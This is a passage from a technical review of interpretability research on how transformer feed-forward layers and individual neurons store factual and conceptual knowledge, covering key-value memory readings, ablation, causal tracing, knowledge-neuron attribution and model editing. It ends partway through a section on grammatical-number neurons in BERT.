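# Where Transformers Keep Facts and Concepts: Evidence from Single Neurons and from Whole Feed-Forward Layers

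## What a feed-forward layer computes, and the units one can intervene on

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example that GPT models reliably continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The models learned this fact during training, as many small adjustments to their weights (the numbers in their matrices) made correct continuations more likely.

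Researchers mostly try to locate the fact in the network by intervention. They change something inside the running model and check whether it still outputs "Seattle". Their answers differ a good deal, partly because they changed different things and meant different things by "located".

### The parts of a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector, which in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. Llama 3.1 8B then has 32 transformer layers in a stack, and each makes two additions to the stream. The attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working side by side, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward layer (often MLP, for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position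 at a time. Writing r for the residual stream and m for the output of the feed-forward layer:

r (after the layer) = r (before the layer) + attention output + m

Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the model retrieves while processing "Space Needle" has to travel through attention to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. There a final matrix converts the residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the stream, and the final matrix is linear, one can split a logit into a term for each head, a term for each feed-forward layer and a term for the original token vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives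 this decomposition, which is exact if one treats the final normalisation of the stream as a fixed rescaling.

A feed-forward layer is wide on the inside. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 14,336 hidden units, or neurons, more than three times as many as the stream has coordinates. If x is the residual stream as the layer receives it, then neuron i computes

aᵢ = g(wᵢ · x)

and the output of the layer is

m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

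The vector wᵢ is the neuron's input vector. Its dot product with x is large when x points in a similar direction, so the neuron works as a detector for some pattern in the stream. The layer applies g, a simple nonlinear function, to each neuron's number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and it scales the output vector vᵢ. The activations change with the input, but wᵢ and vᵢ are weights that stay fixed after training, which is why some researchers read them as the keys and values of a memory.

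Newer models such as Llama use a gated version of the layer. Each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is found by applying g to the first dot product and multiplying the result by the second. The sum formula holds for both gated and ungated layers. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then adds its output vector with the sign reversed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore give two descriptions for each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each sign.

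### Three interventions

One can change a single neuron's activation from aᵢ to aᵢ′. The layer's output then changes from m to m + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)vᵢ. The difference is a multiple of that neuron's output vector vᵢ, but it usually affects every coordinate of m.

One can also change a single coordinate of m. The j-th coordinate is the sum, over all neurons in the layer, of each neuron's activation times the j-th entry of its output vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this sum has 14,336 terms. Setting the coordinate to zero removes one entry from every neuron's contribution but leaves the other entries unchanged, so it doesn't turn off any neuron.

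One can also replace the whole vector m, and with it the contributions of all the neurons. The replacement may come from a run on another prompt, from an average over many texts, or from an optimisation procedure that constructs a vector the layer never produced itself.

An example with two neurons and two coordinates shows how switching off a neuron differs from zeroing a coordinate of the layer's output m. Let v₁ = (2, 1) and v₂ = (−1, 1), with activations 1 and 2. Then m = (2, 1) + (−2, 2) = (0, 3). Switching off the second neuron gives (2, 1), which changes both coordinates, and switching off the first gives (−2, 2). Zeroing the second coordinate gives (0, 0), which matches neither result. The first coordinate of m was already zero because the two neurons' contributions to it, 2 and −2, cancel.

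These units are easy to confuse because papers use the word "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the values that come out of the nonlinearity, and call the coordinates of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". Meng and colleagues describe their method as a search for decisive "neuron activations", but they restore a whole hidden-state vector or the whole output of a module (an entire feed-forward or attention layer). A reader who assumes the two usages mean the same thing will mistake differences between experiments for contradictions.

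### Why the neuron axes are special

The activations and the vector m are both lists of numbers. The usual argument for searching the activations rather than m starts by imagining a layer with no nonlinearity, which would compute xW₁W₂. One could insert a rotation O and its inverse between the two matrices, giving xW₁OO⁻¹W₂. This would change the hidden numbers but not the output, so no single hidden number could be special.

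Because of the nonlinearity, rotating the hidden vector before the activation function and rotating it back afterward can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with the axes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives this as its reason for looking for features among the activations of feed-forward layers. A privileged basis is a reason to expect some alignment but doesn't guarantee it, and a neuron may still respond to several unrelated things.

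Nothing similar happens to the coordinates of m. The layer adds m to the residual stream, which later parts of the network read through their own matrices. Rotating the entire stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the predictions unchanged. The normalisation before each module changes this only slightly. RMSNorm, the kind in Llama, divides the vector by a measure of its size, which rotation doesn't alter, and its learned scaling factors can be folded into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

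Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary in trained models, contrary to the theoretical prediction. The paper rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each dimension. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how large such an effect is across 12 language models. They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of the other, and scored the match on held-out sentences. They then repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's coordinates. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the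 rotated ones. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs, but fell well short of the best axes that a rotation could produce. The stream's coordinates therefore differ from random directions, but only slightly.

The choice between the two lists matters far more for tracing a behaviour than the gap of 0.02 might suggest. When Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, they needed about 100 times fewer units when they used activations instead of coordinates of m. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

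### Two toy examples

Even with the right axes, studying neurons one at a time and studying the module as a whole can lead to opposite conclusions, as simple arithmetic shows. We define the margin as the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, so the model answers correctly when the margin is above zero. We also assume that contributions to the margin add.

In example A, a feed-forward layer has four neurons that contribute +1.0, +0.9, +0.8 and −0.5, and the rest of the network contributes −1.0, so the margin is +1.2.

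| What one removes | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +1.2 | correct |
| the +1.0 neuron | +0.2 | correct |
| the +0.9 neuron | +0.3 | correct |
| the +0.8 neuron | +0.4 | correct |
| the −0.5 neuron | +1.7 | correct |
| the +1.0 and +0.9 neurons | −0.7 | wrong |
| the whole module | −1.0 | wrong |

A researcher who switches off one neuron at a time and counts changed answers would conclude that this layer has nothing to do with the fact, while one who removes the whole module would conclude that the fact depends on it. They disagree because the measure records only whether the answer changed. If the first researcher had recorded the change in margin, the four effects would have added up to +2.2, the same as the module's effect.

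Example B shows the opposite case. Two neurons in the layer contribute +3 and −3 to the margin, and the rest of the network contributes +1, for a total of +1. Removing the whole layer leaves the margin at +1, so the layer looks irrelevant. Removing only the first neuron lowers the margin to −2 and flips the answer. A finer measure of the whole layer's effect would not reveal the two large contributions, because they sum to exactly zero. The effect of removing the first neuron doesn't establish that it stores the fact, however. The model needs that neuron only to offset the second one, and it still answers correctly with both removed.

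In a real network, unlike in the toy examples, removing a contribution also changes what later layers compute, so the measured effect includes those changes as well as the missing term. The effect also depends on what replaces the contribution. The toy examples set it to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider a component's average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. If the +3 neuron in example B contributed about +3 on nearly every text, replacing its contribution with the average would change almost nothing, while setting it to zero would still flip the answer.

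### What "the fact is located here" can mean

At least five different claims go under this one phrase.

- Readable there: a simple classifier, usually called a probe, can recover the fact from the values at that place.
- Necessary: without the component's normal value, the model no longer gives the right answer.
- Sufficient: with the component's normal value put back into a run that otherwise lacks the information, the right answer returns.
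- Selective for that fact: the intervention affects this fact and leaves other facts alone.
- Editable there: a change at that place makes the model give some new answer of the researcher's choosing.

None of these guarantees the others. Readability is the weakest, since a probe shows that information is present but not whether anything uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, yet swapping the values there no longer affected the prediction. In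 the middle layers, swapping them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. It broke a true-or-false probe down into the separate features it draws on and removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing those chosen for alignment alone.

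Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that necessity and sufficiency are different. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the output, so each is necessary, but restoring only one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. In the second, either A or B is enough. Restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. An experimenter who runs only one kind of test will miss components in one of the two circuits. Causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts, corrupts the subject with noise and then restores values, so it tests sufficiency and can miss components in the first kind of circuit.

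Example A fits neither circuit. No single neuron in it is necessary, and none is sufficient, since restoring the strongest one when all four are at zero only raises the margin from −1.0 to 0.0. Any two of the three helpful neurons are enough. In Example B, one neuron is necessary even though the module containing it is not, because removing the whole module also removes the opposing neuron.

Selectivity is measured against a list of what should stay the same, and the choice of list can change the result. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for necessity, sufficiency and selectivity together. For a given fact and question format, they trained a mask to pick out a small set of neurons and attention heads. Switching the set off had to destroy the answer, and copying its normal activations into a prompt with the subject blanked out had to restore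 it. Other facts, and the same fact in other question formats, had to stay intact. The search found such sets for the official languages of countries in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. Switching off a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the question format, and changed accuracy on the other facts and formats by no more than 8%. Copying the activations recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the subject.

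These strong results are evidence against a simple picture of storage. A set that the model needs to answer an open question about France's official language is largely irrelevant when the same fact is tested by multiple choice, so the search locates a fact together with a question format. Elhelo and colleagues also caution that recovering the answer from a set does not show that the set encodes the fact in full, since other parameters may contribute in ways the masks do not capture.

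The claim people most easily mistake for storage is editability, meaning that changing a component can change the answer. In example A, the −0.5 neuron works against the correct answer throughout. Lowering its contribution to −2.0 brings the margin to −0.3, which changes the answer even though the neuron never supported the correct one. Something similar happens in real models. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because probes linked them to truthfulness, and computed the best possible edit at those heads. The edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning did, but the best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked as well on their own, and none of the five was a head where probes did well. These results concern truthfulness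 and attention heads, so they do not carry over directly to facts in feed-forward layers. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports a related finding for facts, that one can overwrite a fact in layers other than those where causal tracing places it. This is a problem for treating the success of rank-one editing, which rewrites a fact through a small change to one weight matrix, as proof of where the fact was stored.

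### Factual and conceptual knowledge

Most of these experiments study factual knowledge in a narrow sense, meaning facts that can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) or (France, capital of, Paris). Triples suit experiments because the subject is a definite stretch of the prompt, which one can corrupt or swap, and the object is usually a word or two whose probability one can measure.

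Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of what a category is and what belongs to it, such as what makes something a tower, or that capitals are cities. The border with factual knowledge is not sharp, because "the Space Needle is a tower" can also be written as a triple. Still, the distinction is useful in practice. When Meng and colleagues edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, they penalize any change in how the model continues the words "Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

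The two kinds of knowledge also call for different tests. Removing a component that holds one fact should leave other facts intact. Removing one that holds the concept of a capital city should affect what the model says about Paris, Austin and many others, so widespread disruption counts against a claim about a fact but may support a claim about a concept. The choice of prompts also depends on which kind of knowledge is being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of copying activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal the components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but not those that detect a political leader or make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both prompts. Finding those requires comparing a leader with somebody who isn't one.

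## What the neurons of feed-forward layers respond to and write

Researchers can study a neuron without changing the model. They can run the model on a large body of text to find which passages activate the neuron, and examine its output vector to see what it would add to the residual stream. These observations can't show whether the model depends on the neuron, which would require testing what happens without it.

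### The layer as a key-value memory

Much of this work starts from an analogy. In a key-value memory, one compares a query x with a list of keys k₁, …, kₙ and gets back a mixture of the corresponding values:

output = Σ pᵢvᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(kᵢ · x)

The weights pᵢ are positive and sum to one. A feed-forward layer computes a very similar sum, Σ aᵢvᵢ, in which the neurons' input vectors act as keys and their output vectors as values. But the activations aᵢ come from a function such as ReLU instead of a softmax, so they need not sum to one and many can be exactly zero.

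The resemblance has been known since the transformer was introduced. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Vaswani and colleagues (2017) with pointing it out, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses it as working notation. The resemblance is purely algebraic and holds even for a layer with random weights, so it is not evidence that the layer stores anything. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) therefore asked what the keys and values of a trained model contain, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

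### What activates a neuron

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The researchers sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text (a prefix is the sentence up to some word) and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. The students labelled a pattern "shallow" if it was something like a repeated word and "semantic" if it was something like a shared topic.

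Every neuron had at least one identifiable pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, 21 of the 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5 ended in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button, the newspapers or a wrestling move. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upward, where one neuron responded to unfinished time ranges and another to text about television shows. Removing the last word of a prefix had less effect on neurons in the upper layers, which is consistent with these neurons responding to more than that word.

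The finding that every neuron has a pattern is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 prefixes and only one annotator looked at each neuron. The 25 prefixes are also a tiny sample, made up of those that activate the neuron most. Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, which would be about ten million in this training text.

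More recent evidence suggests that a description based on the texts that activate a neuron most can fit its moderate activations poorly. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of each neuron they studied in Llama 3.1 8B into several directions. A language model described each direction from the tokens it favours and the texts that activate it most, and the researchers merged the results into a description of the whole neuron. They compared the merged descriptions with ones that others had derived from each neuron's own top-activating texts, using a language model to judge which better explained why the neuron was active on a given text. The merged descriptions had their largest advantage on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons.

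### From the trigger to the next word

If a neuron works like a memory entry, its output vector should relate to what follows the text that activates it. To test this, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, and noted the word with the highest score. They then checked whether this word came next in the training text after the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly.

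The share of neurons showing this agreement was almost zero in layers 1 to 10. It rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5% in the best layer. A random guess would be right 0.0004% of the time, so the connection is real. But that baseline is lenient because it assumes a uniform choice from about 268,000 words, most of them rare.

The neurons that pass this test most clearly seem to store phrases. The top word for one neuron in layer 15 is "part", and 92% of the 50 prefixes that activate it most strongly continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Another neuron writes "line" after "ship of the". Such phrases are a kind of memory, but they are not facts with a subject, a relation and an object.

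The low rate in the early layers has two possible explanations. Neurons there may do something other than predict the next word, or they may write in directions that later layers still have to transform, in which case the final matrix is not the right way to interpret them. Geva and colleagues did not settle which explanation is correct.

### The sum differs from its parts

The same study contains an early sign that a feed-forward layer's output behaves differently from its individual neurons. Geva and colleagues used 4,000 prefixes that the model had not seen in training to compare the word that each layer's whole output ranked first with the words that its individual neurons ranked first. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the neurons' top words in at least about 68% of the examples.

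A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two neurons are active and assign these scores:

| | "river" | "bank" | "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| second neuron | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If one neuron favours "river" and another favours "money", the layer can favour "bank", even though neither neuron puts it first. With hundreds of active neurons, this can happen in far more ways. If a layer with 4,096 neurons could favour only words that one of its neurons puts first, it could favour at most 4,096 of the 268,000 words in the vocabulary.

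When at least one neuron predicted the same word as its layer, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of the examples, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, while other predictions require many neurons.

When a feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, the stream's top word usually stays the same. When it changes, it rarely becomes the top word of the layer's output. More often it becomes a third word that ranked first in neither the stream nor the output.

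The few most active neurons account for only a small part of a feed-forward layer's output, according to a newer measurement. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten highest activations at each position in a middle layer and set the others to zero. The remaining activations accounted for 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 9,216 neurons per layer, and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

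### Reading output vectors as lists of words

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that an output vector predict one particular next word. They asked instead whether the words it favours have something in common. Let E be the matrix that produces the logits, with one row e_w for each token w. The projection of the output vector vᵢ onto the vocabulary is

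rᵢ = Evᵢ

The dot product e_w · vᵢ gives every token w a score that depends only on the weights. When the neuron has activation aᵢ, it adds aᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) to the logit of token w, so the activation determines how strongly the neuron favours the tokens that its weights select. If the score for "tea" is 0.5 higher than the score for "bread" and the activation is 2, the odds of "tea" against "bread" rise by a factor of exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7.

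That calculation holds only for a direct reading of the stream at that point. Later layers may respond to the neuron's output in other ways, and many models normalise the stream before reading it. Geva and colleagues checked the effect of normalisation in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5% on average, so the two readings are similar but not interchangeable.

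For example, the top 30 tokens for one neuron in layer 6 of the Wikipedia model include "front", "ahead", "rear", "aft", "upstream" and "northbound". The annotator assigned 24 of the 30 to a concept of positions and directions, and put a few others, such as "surname", in a second group about naming. The annotator left "hind" out, probably because the dictionary entry supplied with the word described a fish. Such mistakes are one reason Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate the number of concepts.

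They sampled ten output vectors per layer from the 16-layer Wikipedia model and from a 12-layer GPT-2, and had graduate students look for concepts shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors and with the outputs of whole layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that belonged to some concept. For the output vectors and the whole layers, it leaves out groups made up only of function words or punctuation.

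| What the annotators read | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| outputs of whole layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These are shares of tokens, so the first row doesn't mean that 55% of neurons are interpretable. Annotators found an average of 1.5 concepts per output vector in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors.

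The last row is more surprising, because each layer's output is a weighted sum of the vectors in the first row but is no easier to interpret than a random vector. Counting function words and punctuation raises its figures to 39.4% and 46%, though such groups are little help in identifying what the layer contributes. Someone who looked only at module outputs in this way could easily miss concepts that are visible in the neurons. It is also possible to overestimate the importance of a concept that is clear in one neuron's output vector, since it may have little influence on the sum. In most layers, the ten strongest neurons accounted for only about 5% of the total size of all the neurons' contributions.

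Geva and colleagues also examined how words reach the top of the ranking in a 24-layer GPT-2. They looked at the ten strongest neurons in layers where the model's eventual answer moved into first place. The highest score any of these neurons gave the answer averaged 8.5. For words that lost first place, the highest score averaged 4.0, and the mean score over the ten neurons was close to zero. Words mostly lost first place because neurons pushed other words above them, and few neurons pushed the losing words down.

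None of this shows that the model needs a given neuron, since other neurons may be enough without it or may cancel its contribution, as in examples A and B above. The work on "knowledge neurons" is meant to test this need by selecting neurons for particular facts and switching them off.

### What newer models changed

Both studies used small models with ungated layers. In the gated layers of current models, activations can be strongly negative, so the bottom of a neuron's token ranking matters as much as the top. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo 7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive. Inspecting only the neuron's highest-scoring tokens would miss that it promotes "when".

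Gerstner and Schütze compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 gated models by measuring the angles between each neuron's input and output vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also detect, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. Most of these neurons strengthen the direction or add something closely related to it. In the last layers of all 12 models, neurons tend more towards weakening what they detect. Earlier studies of ungated models had found weakening neurons mostly in the early layers of GPT-2, and early neurons in OPT that suppress the tokens they detect. Findings about ungated models may therefore not hold for gated ones.

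They suggest that the strengthening neurons help recall facts, for instance by adding "Dublin" to a stream that already contains "Ireland". They inferred this hypothesis from the weights and left testing it experimentally to future work.

Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of content. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies such neurons, including some that are active only on the first few tokens. Any topic in the texts that activate these neurons most strongly is incidental, so interpreting the neurons by topic would be misleading.

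Later evidence also goes against the claim that people can recognise a pattern in every neuron. In a study by Ye and colleagues, one of the researchers examined the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researcher judged 36 of the neurons uninterpretable and found surface patterns in six and concepts in eight. The stricter standard probably explains part of the difference from the earlier result, since it required a clear pattern overall and not just a resemblance among three texts.

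Sparse autoencoders did no better by this test. They are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers often prefer features to neurons because they expect features to be easier to interpret. The same annotator, who did not know where each item came from, judged 35 of 50 autoencoder features uninterpretable.

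Neurons look more interpretable when they are scored automatically. Ye and colleagues had a language model summarise the texts that activate a neuron and then predict from the summary whether the neuron would be active on new texts. The neurons of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.71 out of 1, and autoencoder features scored 0.78. But neurons in a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.68, so most of the trained neurons' score can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

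Neurons are hard to label partly because most of them mix several concepts, which is related to superposition, the sharing of neurons among many items. Avrahamy and colleagues designed their directions to separate these concepts, and found them from the weights alone. Starting from a neuron's weight vector, they searched for a nearby direction that strongly affects the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. They then masked those tokens and searched again, 50 times per vector. Given one of the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, a language model picked the matching direction's description out of five in 49% to 60% of cases, where chance is 20%. The model therefore still missed the match roughly half the time.

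### A model built so that its memory can be read

In an ordinary transformer, one can't list all the queries that a feed-forward layer might receive. Its input is a residual stream that already contains information from the surrounding text, so researchers have to search large corpora for inputs that activate each key. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed this obstacle by training a different architecture from scratch. Every feed-forward layer receives only the original vector of the current token, x₀, while attention works on the stream r as usual:

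r (after the layer) = r (before the layer) + attention output(r) + m(x₀)

The feed-forward output no longer depends on context, so one can compute each layer's output for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary in advance and store the results in a table.

Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the tokens by the activations they produce in a model with about a billion parameters. Similar tokens activated similar neurons, forming clusters for punctuation, personal names and places, among others. This test is more complete than inspecting 25 prefixes because it covers every possible input, but the layer it examines does a simpler job. The layer's output at "Needle" is the same whether the previous word is "Space" or "Cleopatra's". Anything the model knows about the Space Needle in particular must therefore involve attention, whereas the feed-forward layer in an ordinary transformer can respond to the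 combination of words.

The restriction also makes predictions worse. At 737 million parameters, MemoryLLM's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for a standard model of the same size. Ordinary feed-forward layers evidently use context to improve predictions, which a table indexed by single tokens can't do.

In one experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues scaled down the output of all the feed-forward layers. Halving it cut accuracy by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 70% on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy on four tests they classed as reasoning fell by 1% to 11%. They conclude that the feed-forward memory matters most for recall. The comparison is not entirely fair, because LAMBADA passages are meant to be solvable from context, and on WinoGrande, a two-option reasoning test, the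 model began at 52%, so accuracy had little room to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, is more informative because the model started at 70%, and it still scored 68% with the feed-forward output halved.

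## Switching single neurons on and off

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a neuron for some fact is to set the neuron's activation to zero and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every neuron and every fact would take too long, so researchers usually score the neurons first and intervene on those with the highest scores. The best-known scoring method comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which calls the selected neurons "knowledge neurons".

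Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Unlike GPT models, which continue a text, BERT fills in a masked word using the words on both sides of it. This suits cloze prompts, which are sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The prompts came from PARAREL, a collection written by experts, and covered 34 relations and 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings per relation.

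### How the search selects neurons

The search considers only what neurons do at the position of the blank. For a given prompt, let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when one sets a neuron's activation to a, and let ā be the activation the neuron normally has. Its score is

Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the derivative of P, the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the derivative at 20 evenly spaced points along the way. The general name for this technique is integrated gradients.

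A single derivative, taken at the normal activation, could be misleading. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.30 when the activation is 0, 0.49 when it is 1 and 0.50 when it is 2, the normal value. The curve is almost flat at 2, so the derivative there is close to zero, although switching off the neuron would lower the probability by 0.20. This is one reason a survey of interpretability methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes gradients as a local proxy that doesn't establish causal necessity. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 2 gives the full 0.20, because the integral equals P(ā) − P(0) when only that neuron changes.

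In practice, the score was probably less exact. Treating 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact, but Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds. They presumably moved many neurons from zero to their normal values together. If so, each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

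Dai and colleagues used two thresholds to select neurons from these scores. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. Some of these may respond to the prompt's grammar or wording, so the researchers then kept only neurons that appeared for more than 70% of the different wordings of the same fact. If the wordings are varied enough, they have little in common besides the fact. For each relation, the researchers adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

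The search found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. We learn little about BERT from this average, because the procedure adjusts its threshold until the number is about that size. The concentration in the top layers also partly reflects the procedure's design. The search measures neurons only at the blank, where the model has to produce its answer. This favors neurons that directly raise the answer's score and excludes any neuron that acts only at the word "Ireland". The layers also vary between models. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, ran a modified version of the search on two multilingual models. In the BERT model, the neurons were again mainly in the final layers, but in the GPT model they were in early, middle and final layers.

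In BERT-base, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues instead selected the most active neurons, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. The attribution score therefore picks out neurons that depend on the relation. But about 30% of a fact's knowledge neurons are shared with another fact that has the same relation, so many of them are not specific to one fact.

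### What happens when the neurons are off, or doubled

Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The same changes to the most active neurons lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how likely the runner-up is, as in example A above. About 70% of the original probability remains when the knowledge neurons are off, so the answer can't depend on them alone.

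Dai and colleagues also checked which texts activate the neurons, using sentences from web searches. The average activation at the masked word was 0.485 when the text contained both subject and object and the object was masked. It was 0.019 when the text contained only the subject and a random word was masked. However, the masked word is always something like a city in the first group and can be any word in the second, so a neuron that helps predict city names in general would show the same difference.

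Individual examples avoid that problem. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences name Dublin and Ireland, so the neurons also respond to the relation between them, or perhaps just to the word "capital".

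Finally, Dai and colleagues switched neurons off permanently by setting their output vectors to zero. For each of four relations, such as place of birth, they chose the 20 neurons that were knowledge neurons for the most facts. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on the others. This is good evidence that the effect was selective, but weaker evidence that knowledge was erased. BERT's perplexity on places of birth was 1,450 before the change, about as bad as guessing uniformly among 1,450 words, so there was little knowledge to lose. On country of citizenship, where BERT's predictions were best, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38.

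### The same search finds neurons for grammar

If the search finds stored facts, we might expect it to behave differently when there is no fact to find. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested this with grammatical number in BERT in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used sentences in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with the next noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". They gave the search 1,000 sentences containing the same pair of words, instead of several wordings of one fact.

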